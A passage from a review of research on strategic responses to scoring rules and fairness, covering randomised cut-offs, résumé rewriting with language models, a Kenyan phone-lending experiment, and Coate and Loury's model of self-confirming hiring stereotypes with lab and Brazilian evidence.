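| 0.45 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 20 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, the decision-maker accepts 50 applicants from A and 40 from B, and nobody else finds it worth trying to reach the cut-off. To equalise the acceptance rates, the decision-maker lowers the cut-off to 0.6, which would admit 50 from each group on past data. But the 30 members of A who score 0.45 can now raise their scores to the cut-off, while their counterparts in B cannot. The decision-maker therefore accepts 80 from A and 50 from B, and the gap grows from 10 to 30.

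*Partial Fairness Awareness* calls this outcome fairness reversal and takes the general result from earlier work by Estornell and colleagues (2023). Hiding the constraint is also unsatisfactory. In the paper's model, it lowers the expected number of qualified people who get in and raises costs in both groups because applicants aim at the wrong target.

As a compromise, *Partial Fairness Awareness* proposes publishing a list of possible constraints, such as equal selection rates, equalized odds or none, without revealing which one is in force. With four possibilities, an applicant might first give each a probability of 25%. The applicant chooses the change with the best expected result, sees the decision, revises the probabilities and tries again. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the paper reports smaller gaps between groups and more acceptances of qualified people than under full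 publicity or full secrecy.

It also proves that applicants' beliefs converge on the true constraint. This is reassuring about wasted effort but less reassuring about reversal, because applicants who have worked out the rule can exploit it as easily as if they had been told. Any lasting protection against reversal would have to come from what happens while they are learning. The scheme also needs people who apply many times, so it suits credit cards better than university admission.

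### Near-identical applicants on either side of a cut-off

Group constraints do not stop a rule from treating two people in the same group very differently. At the lender's cut-off of 730, a borrower who starts at 700 pays $300 to reach it and gets the loan. A borrower who starts at 699 would have to pay $310 for a loan worth $305, so does not pay and gets no loan.

Zuo and Khalili prove that any fixed cut-off that leaves some people out of reach produces such a jump. Strategic behaviour only moves the jump from the published cut-off down to the lowest score from which the cut-off is worth reaching. Individual fairness requires the difference in treatment between two people to be at most some constant M times the distance between them. If scores can take any value, two borrowers on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together while the difference in their treatment stays the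 same, so no M is large enough. This applies to both the decision and the money spent.

For the borrowers, however, the two jumps nearly cancel out. The one who started at 700 ends up $5 better off, and the one who started at 699 neither gains nor loses. A fixed cut-off therefore looks much less unfair when judged by what people have left after paying for acceptance. This defence depends on the assumption that everyone values the loan at $305.

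Zuo and Khalili's remedy is to draw the cut-off at random, with a cap on the probability that it falls in any narrow band of scores. If the cap is 1% per point, the possible cut-offs must cover at least 100 points, and one point of starting score changes the chance of a loan by at most one percentage point. To find the most accurate distribution, the method divides the range into bins, estimates the error rate for cut-offs in each, and gives the bins with the lowest error rates as much probability as the cap allows. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

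Applicants in this model respond to the cut-off actually drawn, whereas the borrowers in the earlier lottery example responded to their chances. The guarantee therefore applies to applicants' prospects before the draw. If the cut-off drawn is 730, the borrowers at 699 and 700 are back in their original position.

Capping unfairness reduced accuracy much more in one test than in another. Zuo and Khalili measured unfairness by the largest difference in expected decisions between any two people, relative to the distance between them, and accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On 5,000 simulated borrowers drawn from real credit score distributions, the strictest cap cut unfairness from 4.42 to 0.10, while F1 fell from 0.986 to 0.975. On records of 18,692 law students, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, even the loosest cap lowered F1 from 0.680 to 0.587.

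Randomising left the difference in selection rates between Black and white borrowers at about 36 percentage points. When the researchers added a group constraint that cut the difference to 5 points, F1 fell to 0.756. The method also requires a single scale on which the distance between two positions determines how hard it is to move between them. Such a scale is hard to find when applicants can change many features, some more easily than others.

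### Equal incentives for worthwhile effort

The constraints so far apply to decisions or to costs. In *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning*, Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata (2025) instead constrain the effort that a scoring rule induces. An outside party, such as a regulator, marks some features as worth improving, and the decision-maker must keep the difference between the two groups' efforts on those features within a tolerance β. Within that limit, the decision-maker chooses the rule's weights w to maximise accuracy or total welfare.

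Applicants in the model do not see w. They look at the features and scores of people in their own group and estimate the weights from those. If everyone they know left school at the same age, the scores contain no information about how much education counts. The model assumes that cautious applicants then treat its weight as zero and put no effort into it. The effort of a member of group g is

e = A⁻¹ Cᵀ Π w,

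where Π keeps only the part of the rule that the group can learn about, C records how improving one feature affects others, and A contains the group's costs. A group can therefore make less effort because effort costs more or because its members cannot see that it pays.

With one visible feature and no spillovers, the formula reduces to w/a, where a sets how quickly costs rise. If w is 1 and a is 1 for one group and 2 for the other, their efforts are 1 and 0.5. Halving w halves the difference, but it also halves everybody's effort. Setting w to zero equalises incentives by rewarding nobody, so the constraint is useful only alongside an objective that penalises this. With several features, the decision-maker can do better by shifting weight towards those that both groups can see and afford to improve.

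Efthymiou and colleagues tested the trade-off on income data, with education, occupation and type of employer as the desirable features. They split the population by age, by country and by education. Accuracy fell most with the education split, and the loss shrank most slowly as they relaxed the tolerance. With the other two splits, accuracy recovered quickly, even when the groups had different costs. This makes sense because when groups differ in the very features that a rule should reward, equalising incentives means giving up the most informative part of the score. A regulator is also most likely to want the constraint when groups differ in this way.

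A regulator may object only when the advantaged group has the stronger incentive. This one-sided version of the constraint is harder to compute, so Efthymiou and colleagues search a smaller set of rules that all satisfy it and bound the resulting loss of accuracy or welfare. Ordinary fairness constraints are no substitute for constraining incentives, because they can make incentives less equal. Efthymiou and colleagues cite work by Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) in which equalising acceptance rates or true positive rates had this effect.

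### Scoring each résumé twice

Job applicants can now use a language model to rewrite a résumé in seconds at almost no cost, but some use better models than others and some use none. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) adapts the screening game to this situation. The groups differ in the quality of their models instead of in the cost of making changes, and the result of a rewrite is partly random. A rewrite changes style, such as vocabulary and layout, but not facts such as years of experience. Applicants submit whichever version scores higher.

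The employer cannot tell who used which model. Under the two-ticket scheme, it runs every submitted résumé through a model of its own, scores both versions and keeps the higher score. An applicant whose original résumé falls short now fails only if both rewrites fail:

chance of rejection = chance the applicant's rewrite fails × chance the employer's rewrite fails.

Suppose a qualified applicant's rewrite succeeds 60% of the time with a good model and 20% with a poor one, and the employer's rewrite succeeds 50% of the time. The chance of acceptance then rises from 60% to 80% for applicants with the good model and from 20% to 60% for those with the poor one, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20.

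Cohen and colleagues consider an employer that wants to accept as many qualified people as possible without accepting anyone unqualified. They prove that if the employer's best cut-off stays the same, the scheme never widens the gap between the groups' true positive rates and never lowers either rate. The scheme is in effect a subsidy in kind, and this condition rules out the increase in the cut-off that caused the harm in Hu and colleagues' example. The condition holds if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use, because the cut-off is then already high enough to exclude unqualified people with the best rewrites. A stronger model might lift some unqualified people above the cut-off.

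In theory, repeating the rewrite many times eliminates the gap, but the proof requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the applicants' best model. Both conditions hold only if the two models are equally good.

The test used 520 real résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. An open-source program scored each résumé by how closely its wording matched a job advertisement. An applicant counted as qualified if their occupation matched the job. Cohen and colleagues gave a random half of the applicants GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and gave the other half a weaker model or none.

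| Job | Weaker group's model | Qualified accepted, one score | Qualified accepted, two scores | Gap, one score | Gap, two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project manager | None | 11% | 14% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Project manager | GPT-3.5 | 9% | 11% | 9 points | 8 points |
| Designer | None | 22% | 38% | 27 points | 1 point |
| Designer | GPT-3.5 | 26% | 30% | 15 points | 8 points |

The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no model at all. When that group had GPT-4o-mini, which is closer in quality to GPT-4o, there was little or no gap to remove. Even with two scores, the employer rejected most of the qualified applicants, because the cut-off had to be very strict to exclude nearly everyone unqualified. The cut-off also shifted slightly, rising from 84.3 to 86.1 in one check for the project manager job, so the guarantee applied only approximately.

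The scheme's main advantage over the other repairs is that the employer doesn't need to know applicants' groups. But it treats style as noise. For a job that involves writing, an applicant's own prose is evidence of ability, so rewriting every résumé makes good and bad writers harder to tell apart.

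## How people respond to scoring rules in experiments and markets

In the models so far, every applicant knows the rule, knows how much effort or money each change takes, and raises their score just enough to be accepted. A few people do behave like this. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a fraudster who studied a phone-based lender for months with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. Most borrowers know less and try less hard. A decision-maker who raises the cut-off to offset gaming that never happens will turn away qualified people.

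### Paying Kenyans to use their phones like somebody else

Björkegren and colleagues tested the assumptions on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery levels. It imitated apps that lend money based on such data. About 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from one of these apps at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid small rewards instead.

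Each week the app assigned every participant an offer at random. In control weeks the payment did not depend on behaviour, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid for one behaviour under a simple rule, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. In the last part of the study, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high-income earners. Some saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

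The payment rises smoothly with the score, so there is no cut-off to reach and everybody has some reason to respond. Suppose a rule pays α + βx for an amount x of one behaviour, and moving away from one's usual amount x₀ costs ½c(x − x₀)². A participant does best to continue until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives

x* = x₀ + β/c.

The simple rules varied β at random, so the researchers could estimate c from the change in behaviour. The estimate was 0.48 for making a call, so an extra cent per call should produce about two more calls a week. It was 0.035 for sending a text, so an extra cent per text should produce nearly 30 more texts a week. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, and almost nobody could change the average length of their calls.

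An ordinary statistical method chooses α and β to fit the behaviour that people showed before anyone rewarded it. The "strategy-robust" method of Björkegren and colleagues fits the behaviour that the rule itself will produce. If y is the payment a person ought to receive, it minimises

E[(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²].

With many behaviours, β becomes a list of weights and a matrix of costs takes the place of c.

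Responding to the rule raises a person's payment by β²/c. If c is the same for everyone, the decision-maker can subtract this from α and leave β alone, much as the lender did by raising its cut-off. If c varies between people, no single deduction works. When β is 2, a person with c = 1 gains 4 and one with c = 4 gains only 1, and the rule does not distinguish between them. The method therefore tends to shift weight away from behaviours that some people can change easily.

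Lenders more often keep the rule secret and retrain it on new data when it stops working. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours that were ten times harder to change for a random half of the population. The ordinary rule had a squared error of 0.25 on past data and about 4,200 once people responded. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400, because each new rule dropped the behaviour people had just been changing and the next one took it up again. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 7. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to make gaming severe, and real participants did much less damage.

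### What disclosure cost

The table compares the two kinds of rule across all the characteristics the app tried to guess. The error is the typical (root mean squared) gap between what the app paid people and what their true characteristics entitled them to.

| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed | Predicted error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 | $7.78 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.02 |

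Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. If the decision-maker had switched to the robust rule when disclosing, error would have been only 9.3% higher than with the hidden standard rule. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this figure at about 8%. Disclosing the robust rule increased its error by 11% compared with keeping it hidden.

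When all the characteristics are pooled, the robust rule's advantage under disclosure is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021), but for income alone the difference was small and could easily be noise. The advantage may also be larger than a lender should expect. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in an online appendix that they chose characteristics partly because the two methods produced sufficiently different rules, and that these characteristics may be unusually sensitive to manipulation.

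The last column tests the best-response assumption. The model predicted the error of the robust rule well but greatly overestimated the damage to the standard one. People evidently passed up much of the available gain. A decision-maker using the model would have ranked the two rules correctly but might have raised a cut-off much too far.

Participants behaved very differently when they knew the rule. High earners in the sample made more calls, sent fewer texts and received more. Participants who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended, if anything, to make fewer calls and send more texts. Across all the characteristics, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when it was hidden, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. Most of the individual estimates are too imprecise to be informative on their own, but the contrast suggests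 that people who had to guess the rule often guessed wrong.

The participants who saw the formula had more help than most loan applicants get. Each rule used at most three behaviours, the researchers rounded the weights because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals, and the calculator did the arithmetic. The 75% is therefore evidence about people who have a short formula and a tool for exploring it, which is very different from having only FICO's list of approximate weights.

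### Who found it easier to respond

People differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. This is the same ratio assumed between groups A and B in the two-group example, but here it separates individuals. The best predictor Björkegren and colleagues found was whether people described their technical skills as advanced, and those who did found changes only 9% easier on average. Most of the variation came from factors the researchers did not observe.

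The experiment compared the overall accuracy of the rules, not their errors for men and women or for rich and poor, so it did not test group fairness. The researchers avoided gender as a characteristic to guess because participants might have found it culturally inappropriate. A 9% gap between people with more and less technical skill is weak evidence about the gap between, for example, families who can and cannot pay for test preparation.

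A rule that is robust in this sense could even increase the advantage of people who can change their behaviour more easily. If the people who deserve a higher score also find it easier to change a behaviour, the change is itself evidence in their favour, and the method tends to give that behaviour more weight. Suppose richer borrowers repay more often and can also buy points more cheaply. A lender that cares only about accuracy would then have a reason to reward buying points, to the disadvantage of poor borrowers who would have repaid. The method does not prevent this unless the designer adds one of the constraints on burden or effort from the previous section.

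### Misjudging which features count

People can also misjudge a scoring rule's weights even when they can see them. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, model applicants who respond sensibly to the rule as they misperceive it.

Suppose an applicant needs a total score of 70. The first feature counts for 80% of the score and the second for 20%, but applicants believe that each counts for half. The effort needed to change a feature is the square of the change, so reaching the score takes less effort if applicants change both features, and someone who thinks they count equally will raise both by the same amount. Assume that acceptance is worth the effort to every applicant.

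| Starting features | True total | Believed total | Change made to each feature | Final true total | Cost paid | Lowest cost of reaching 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 70 | 62 | 65 | 5 | 67 | 50 | 94 |
| 70 and 50 | 66 | 60 | 10 | 76 | 200 | 24 |

The first applicant is strong in the feature that hardly counts, so the target looks closer than it is, and the applicant undershoots, spends 50 and is rejected. The second is strong in the feature that matters, overshoots by six points and spends more than eight times what was necessary. Other applicants make no effort because they wrongly believe they have already passed or have no chance, and some who have already passed spend on changes they did not need.

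Ebrahimi and colleagues then ran a user study to see whether people make mistakes of this kind. Participants had a limited budget for raising the features that an algorithm would score. The amount needed to change a feature varied in steps, so putting the whole budget into one feature was not the best choice. Participants tended to underrate the most important feature and overrate the least important. The bias grew when the algorithm used more features or when the weights were more unequal. When the weights were similar, some people put too much into whichever feature started lower, perhaps because it seemed to need the most attention.

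Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a decision-maker can be worse off when applicants are bad at gaming, if many qualified applicants undershoot while unqualified ones overshoot. The lender's cut-off of 730 is vulnerable to this because it relies on a borrower who starts at 710 gaining 20 points. A borrower who misreads the formula and gains only 15 loses a loan that the lender wanted to make. As the lender raises its cut-off to offset gaming, a larger number of qualified borrowers have to respond correctly to get a loan.

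This affects the case for transparency. In Kenya, people who were told the rule and given a calculator mostly responded in the right direction. The user study suggests that without such help, people given a list of weights can make serious mistakes, especially with the complicated rules that machine learning usually produces. Applicants with access to good advice would presumably make fewer mistakes, which would create another unequal burden, though neither study measured this.

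### When a costly signal becomes almost free

Language models have changed how much effort it takes to write a response, across a whole market at once. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short tasks with an asking price and a written proposal. Galdin says in the Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer there gets about 60 applications within a few minutes, so any information beyond the price is valuable.

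Galdin and Silbert used a language model to rate how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on the application. Before language models were widely used, a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and the workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

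This is signalling in the sense of the economist Michael Spence, whose 1973 model explains how a demanding action can convey information. Tailoring a proposal can signal skill without making anyone a better programmer, provided that good programmers find it easier and so do more of it. In the screening model of Hu and colleagues, differences in difficulty instead make the signal less informative, because they depend on group membership and not on qualification.

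In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took more effort were, if anything, less tailored. Once language models were in wide use, employers would pay much less than before for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

Language models may also have changed which jobs employers posted and how productive workers were, so these comparisons do not show who lost. Galdin and Silbert therefore estimated a model of the earlier market and simulated it with written proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers had to rely on price and on visible characteristics such as reputation, which explained only about 3% of the variation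 in ability. More able workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs of doing the job, which made it harder for them to compete on price.

In the simulation, wages fell by 5% and the total benefit to workers fell by 4%, even though workers no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained slightly, because lower wages more than made up for less able workers. They would therefore have little reason of their own to restore the lost information.

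The simulation removes the signal completely, but other evidence suggests the real loss is smaller in some settings. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4–9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on a good letter written by a person.

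Raising the cut-off, the usual remedy, fails when changes become this cheap. If a point cost the lender's borrowers 10 cents instead of $10, the lender would have to raise its cut-off by 3,050 points, far above the maximum of any credit score. The lender would do better to use a feature that is still expensive to change, or to give everybody the cheap improvement, as the two-ticket résumé scheme does.

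### Which assumptions hold up

The Kenyan data support the idea that people respond to what a disclosed rule rewards. Björkegren and colleagues found that changes in behaviour were roughly proportional to the reward, as their cost formula implies, although people seemed to react less to penalties. The evidence does not fit well with the assumptions that everyone has the same cost of changing behaviour, knows the rule fully and makes an exact best response, so a designer has to measure how far people depart from each.

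A survey may be a cheap substitute for an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to various rewards. The costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations of disclosed rules for guessing income, using the survey-based costs still reduced the error from $3.88 to $3.64, close to the $3.59 achieved with the measured costs. It did not improve guesses of intelligence. Rough estimates can thus be useful on average, even though the worst-case theorem Podimata describes offers no guarantee for them.

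Cost differences between groups are harder to estimate than cost differences between behaviours. When Björkegren and colleagues repeated their analysis with only one rewarded week per person, the estimated costs of the various behaviours hardly changed. But across random selections of weeks, the standard deviation of the estimated cost gap between people with more and less technical skill was more than ten times the gap found in the full data. Models of unequal burden depend on this kind of gap, and a lender that sees each applicant once would struggle to measure it. Any estimate would also need regular updating, since a new writing tool can change applicants' costs within months.

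## Hiring standards that shape who invests in skills

A hiring standard can affect how many people learn to do the job, and employers rely on the number of qualified people when they decide how strict to be with the next applicants. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified and judge the group strictly, fewer members may find training worthwhile, and the expectation comes true. Coate and Loury (1993) showed in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* that this can happen to one of two groups that start out identical.

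### How a belief confirms itself

In the model, workers belong to group B or group W, and employers decide which workers to put in a better job. The job pays both groups the same, so employers can discriminate only by withholding it. Each worker knows their own cost of becoming qualified, in money, study or effort, and decides whether to invest. G(c) is the share of workers whose cost is c or less, and it is the same in both groups. An employer then sees the worker's group and a noisy signal θ, such as a test result, but not whether the worker invested. Qualified workers tend to have higher signals.

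The job is worth ω to a worker. An employer gains x_q by giving it to a qualified worker and loses x_u by giving it to an unqualified one. An employer who believes that a share π of a group is qualified sets the standard

s*(π) = the lowest θ at which x_q/x_u ≥ ((1 − π)/π) · (f_u(θ)/f_q(θ)),

where f_u(θ) and f_q(θ) are the likelihoods of that signal from an unqualified and a qualified worker. A more optimistic belief gives a lower standard. Workers invest if this costs no more than they expect to gain, so the belief is correct when

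π = G(ω · [F_u(s*(π)) − F_q(s*(π))]).

F_u and F_q are the probabilities that an unqualified and a qualified worker, respectively, fall short of the standard, so F_u − F_q is how much being qualified raises a worker's chance of meeting it. These two conditions define an equilibrium and must hold for each group separately. If more than one value of π satisfies them, employers can hold different beliefs about groups B and W and be right about both.

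For example, suppose the job is worth $10,000 to a worker and the costs of qualifying are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. An employer gains $3,000 from a qualified worker and loses $9,000 on an unqualified one. Qualified workers pass a test 40% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unqualified workers fail 80% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. (The numbers are invented, but the three-result test is Coate and Loury's.)

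Employers accept everyone who passes and reject everyone who fails, so they only have to decide about workers with unclear results. If 80 of every 100 workers are qualified, 48 qualified and 4 unqualified workers get unclear results, and employers profit by accepting them all. If only 40 are qualified, 24 qualified and 12 unqualified workers get unclear results, and employers would lose more than they gain by accepting them. Employers break even by accepting unclear results when half the group is qualified.

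| Unclear results | Chance of the job if qualified | Chance if unqualified | Gain from investing | Share who invest | Share who get the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100% | 20% | $8,000 | 80% | 84% |
| Rejected | 40% | 0% | $4,000 | 40% | 16% |

Both rows are equilibria. Employers who are lenient with W and strict with B will find that 80% of W and 40% of B are qualified, just as they believed. They may conclude that B workers are less able by nature, although the only difference is how employers treat them. B workers and employers would be better off if all employers were lenient with both groups, but no single employer can bring this about, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet.

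### Requiring equal hiring rates

The simplest remedy is to require one standard for both groups, which would give them the same reason to invest. Coate and Loury do not pursue this remedy because a regulator rarely sees everything an employer relied on. Compliance might be easier to check when the decision comes from an algorithm whose inputs and cut-off are on record. Coate and Loury instead study a rule that requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group.

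In the example, employers would have to close the gap between an 84% acceptance rate for W workers and a 16% rate for B workers. If W workers make up more than about 81% of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to keep the W standard unchanged and accept more B workers. Accepting every B worker with an unclear result raises the group's acceptance rate to only 52%, so employers must also accept two-thirds of the B workers who fail. An unqualified B worker then has a 73% chance of getting the job, so training is worth only $2,667, and the share of B workers who invest falls from 40% to 27%. Employers then have to accept even more B workers who fail to reach 84%, and the share who invest falls to 22% before settling at 20%.

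Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Employers correctly believe that B workers are less qualified and lower the standard for them to comply, which gives B workers less reason to qualify. The two groups have equal selection rates and, in this example, equal true positive rates, since every qualified worker gets the job. But 80% of unqualified B workers also get it, compared with 20% of unqualified W workers. The incentive to invest depends on how much qualifying raises a worker's chance of being hired, so equalizing either rate does not protect it. Equalized odds would protect it but is harder to enforce.

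An 80% investment rate in both groups would also be an equilibrium under the rule, but a small error would upset it. If employers believed that 75% of B workers were qualified, they would accept a fifth of those who failed, and investment would drop to 64%, then keep falling until it reached 20%.

The same rule works well if the job is worth only $5,000 and an employer gains $3,000 from a good hire and loses $3,000 on a bad one. Without the rule, the two equilibria are investment rates of 40% and 20%. With the rule, and W still a large majority, investment among B rises from 20% to 30%, then 34%, and eventually 40%. The regulator could then drop the rule and investment would stay at 40%.

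The outcomes differ because lowering a standard has two effects on the share of a group that gets the job. More of the existing workers meet the standard, but fewer people may train. If the first effect is always larger, each hiring rate comes from only one standard, so equal hiring rates imply equal standards and equal beliefs. If the second is larger over some range, two very different standards can produce the same rate, as they do at 84%. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that the requirement will remove the stereotype if the signal is a weak indicator of who invested, or if training would not be worthwhile for the average worker even with the strongest incentives.

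A hiring preference can have a similar side effect even without a false stereotype. Suppose B workers invest less only because training costs them more. A modest preference widens the skill gap if standards are already so low that lowering them further discourages training. If standards are so high that even qualified workers often miss out, the same preference encourages B workers to train and narrows the gap.

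Coate and Loury generally favour paying B workers a bonus for getting the better job. In the first example, a $3,000 bonus raises investment under strict treatment from 40% to 52%, which is enough to make employers accept unclear results. The regulator can then phase the bonus out, and 80% of B workers will still invest. A $1,000 bonus raises investment to only 44%, and the gain disappears when the bonus ends. Paying employers can also work, but it is riskier. A payment of $1,500 for each B worker they place would persuade them to accept unclear results. A payment above $9,000 would cover the whole loss on an unqualified worker, so employers would accept every B worker and none would train. If employers accept no B workers at all, a worker bonus of any size gives B workers no reason to invest, because none of them can earn it.

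### When groups show their skills differently

Coate and Loury assume that a qualified worker looks the same whichever group they come from. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, drop this assumption and replace the single signal with any set of features that a learned classifier might use. Recommendation letters, for instance, may stress different traits in equally competent men and women. The decision-maker retrains its classifier after each round of investment, and a member of group a invests if

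w · (TPR_a − FPR_a) > C,

where w is the value of acceptance, C is the person's cost, and TPR_a and FPR_a are the chances of acceptance for qualified and unqualified members of the group. This is the same incentive as in Coate and Loury's model.

If one rule can identify every qualified person in both groups, the only equilibrium with any investment is the best one. Problems arise when each group has its own perfect rule but the two rules differ. Suppose acceptance is worth $8,000, costs are again spread evenly up to $10,000, and the perfect rule for either group misjudges 20% of the people in the other. The decision-maker must use one rule for everybody. If it uses group 1's perfect rule, 80% of group 1 invests. In group 2, qualified people have an 80% chance of acceptance and unqualified people have a 20% chance, so only 48% invest.

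In the model, retraining preserves this inequality when the groups are the same size and the decision-maker gains more from accepting a qualified person than it loses from accepting an unqualified one. More people in group 1 are qualified, so the decision-maker does best to keep judging that group accurately. A compromise rule would misjudge 10% of each group and lead 64% of each to invest, but any small difference between the groups would push the system towards one group. If the loss is larger than the gain, retraining instead switches back and forth between the two rules, because the decision-maker then gains more by being accurate about the group with fewer qualified people.

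Separate rules solve the problem in this setting, since each group gets its own perfect rule and 80% of each invests. In Coate and Loury's example, by contrast, separate standards for identical groups sustained the stereotype. Liu and colleagues' guarantee depends on judging each group perfectly. When qualified and unqualified people in the same group can look alike, a group with its own rule can settle into a low-investment equilibrium that a joint rule would have helped it avoid.

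Liu and colleagues illustrated this with the same credit scores as Milli and colleagues, plus invented costs of becoming able to repay. When costs were evenly spread, separate rules raised investment among white and Asian borrowers and lowered it among Black and Hispanic borrowers, each by less than three percentage points. When costs were chosen to create several equilibria, separate rules could leave one group investing far less than under a joint rule, depending on where that group started. The simulation shows that this harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but not how often it would occur.

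Liu and colleagues prove that subsidising a group's cost of real investment creates an equilibrium with more investment than before, even when no rule can judge the group perfectly. By contrast, the subsidy that Hu and colleagues study, for gaming that doesn't improve skills, could leave every applicant worse off. However, Liu and colleagues' proof does not guarantee that retraining will reach the better equilibrium. In their simulations, a very large subsidy for Black borrowers made those borrowers' investment cycle around a lower average, and large subsidies sometimes reduced investment among other groups.

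Both models assume that people can decide to become qualified, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a capable business owner may still default because of an economic shock. Their model also assumes that the decision-maker knows the error rates for everyone, including the people it rejects.

### Two laboratory tests

*Implementation and removal of an affirmative-action quota* (Feltovich, Gangadharan and Kidd, 2013) tested the three-result model with 90 students in Melbourne. The students played B workers, while a computer played the employers and the W workers. In each round, a student drew a cost between 0 and 100 points and decided whether to invest for a better chance at a job worth 100 points more. The instructions did not mention discrimination or quotas. When the quota took effect, students saw only that their chances of getting the job had changed.

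| Predicted effect of the quota | Predicted investment: before, during, after | Observed investment: before, during, after |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the stereotype | 10%, 40%, 40% | 45%, 51%, 48% |
| Patronising, but investment rises | 10%, 20%, 10% | 41%, 36%, 31% |
| Patronising, and investment falls | 40%, 20%, 40% | 59%, 46%, 48% |

The last row has the same predicted shares as the worked example, and average investment fell under the quota. But investment also tended to decline over the rounds. Once Feltovich and colleagues allowed for this trend, the effect of introducing the quota was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. After the first few rounds, it was also too uncertain to distinguish from the predicted fall of 20 points. Removing the quota raised investment, as the model predicts. In the same analysis, the quota increased investment in the other two cases.

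Students invested more than predicted throughout, by 8 to 35 percentage points, perhaps because they wanted to do well in front of the researchers. They responded to costs, but without the sharp switch from investing to not investing that a best response requires. The experiment therefore gives weak support to the patronising prediction. It also tests only half of the model, because a formula set the computer's beliefs about B workers.

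In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) assigned 268 participants to be firms, green workers or purple workers. Firms chose whether to hire and workers chose whether to invest, without seeing each other's choice, though everyone could see the average past behaviour towards each colour. For the first ten rounds, investing cost purple workers three times as much as it cost green workers. The researchers then made the costs equal, later paid firms a subsidy for hiring purple workers, and finally removed the subsidy.

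| Subsidy for hiring a purple worker | Purple hired before | Purple hired during | Purple hired after | Green hired before | Green hired after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens for 10 rounds | 52% | 70% | 42% | 89% | 72% |
| 900 tokens for 10 rounds | 54% | 86% | 52% | 90% | 78% |
| 200 tokens for 20 rounds | 63% | 85% | 63% | 83% | 71% |

The gap in hiring outlasted the difference in costs that caused it, which supports the idea of self-fulfilling beliefs. The subsidies closed the gap, but it returned when they ended, even after a payment so large that firms should have hired purple workers whatever they believed. The longer subsidy left a smaller gap, which Dianat and colleagues take as a sign that duration matters. But the gap shrank because firms hired fewer green workers, while they hired purple workers no more often than before the subsidy.

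Participants also reported their beliefs, and 85% of their choices were best responses to those reported beliefs. A temporary policy can work only if employers change their minds while it lasts, but firms' beliefs about purple workers changed much less than their hiring did. Dianat and colleagues calculated that firms would have hired purple workers less than half the time without the money, given the beliefs they held during the short subsidies.

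This experiment could not have produced a patronising equilibrium, because its workers gained most from investing when they were certain of being hired. Purple workers accordingly invested more during the subsidy. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, certainty of being hired discourages investment. Which assumption fits depends on whether skill still benefits workers after they are hired.

### Preparation and persistence in Brazil

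University admissions in Brazil provide evidence from a setting with much higher stakes. For its 2005 entrance exam, the public university UNICAMP gave applicants from public high schools 30 bonus points, or 30% of a standard deviation, and another 10 points if they declared themselves Black, mixed-race or indigenous. *Redistribution without distortion* (Estevan, Gall and Morin, 2018) measured effort by comparing applicants' actual exam scores with those predicted from their characteristics, including a measure of ability. If the bonus had made public-school applicants complacent, their scores should have fallen relative to those of private-school applicants.

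The difference between the two groups was essentially zero, and applicants near the admission threshold showed no clear response either. Almost 10% of those admitted would not have got in without the policy, which is about the share expected if nobody had changed their behaviour.

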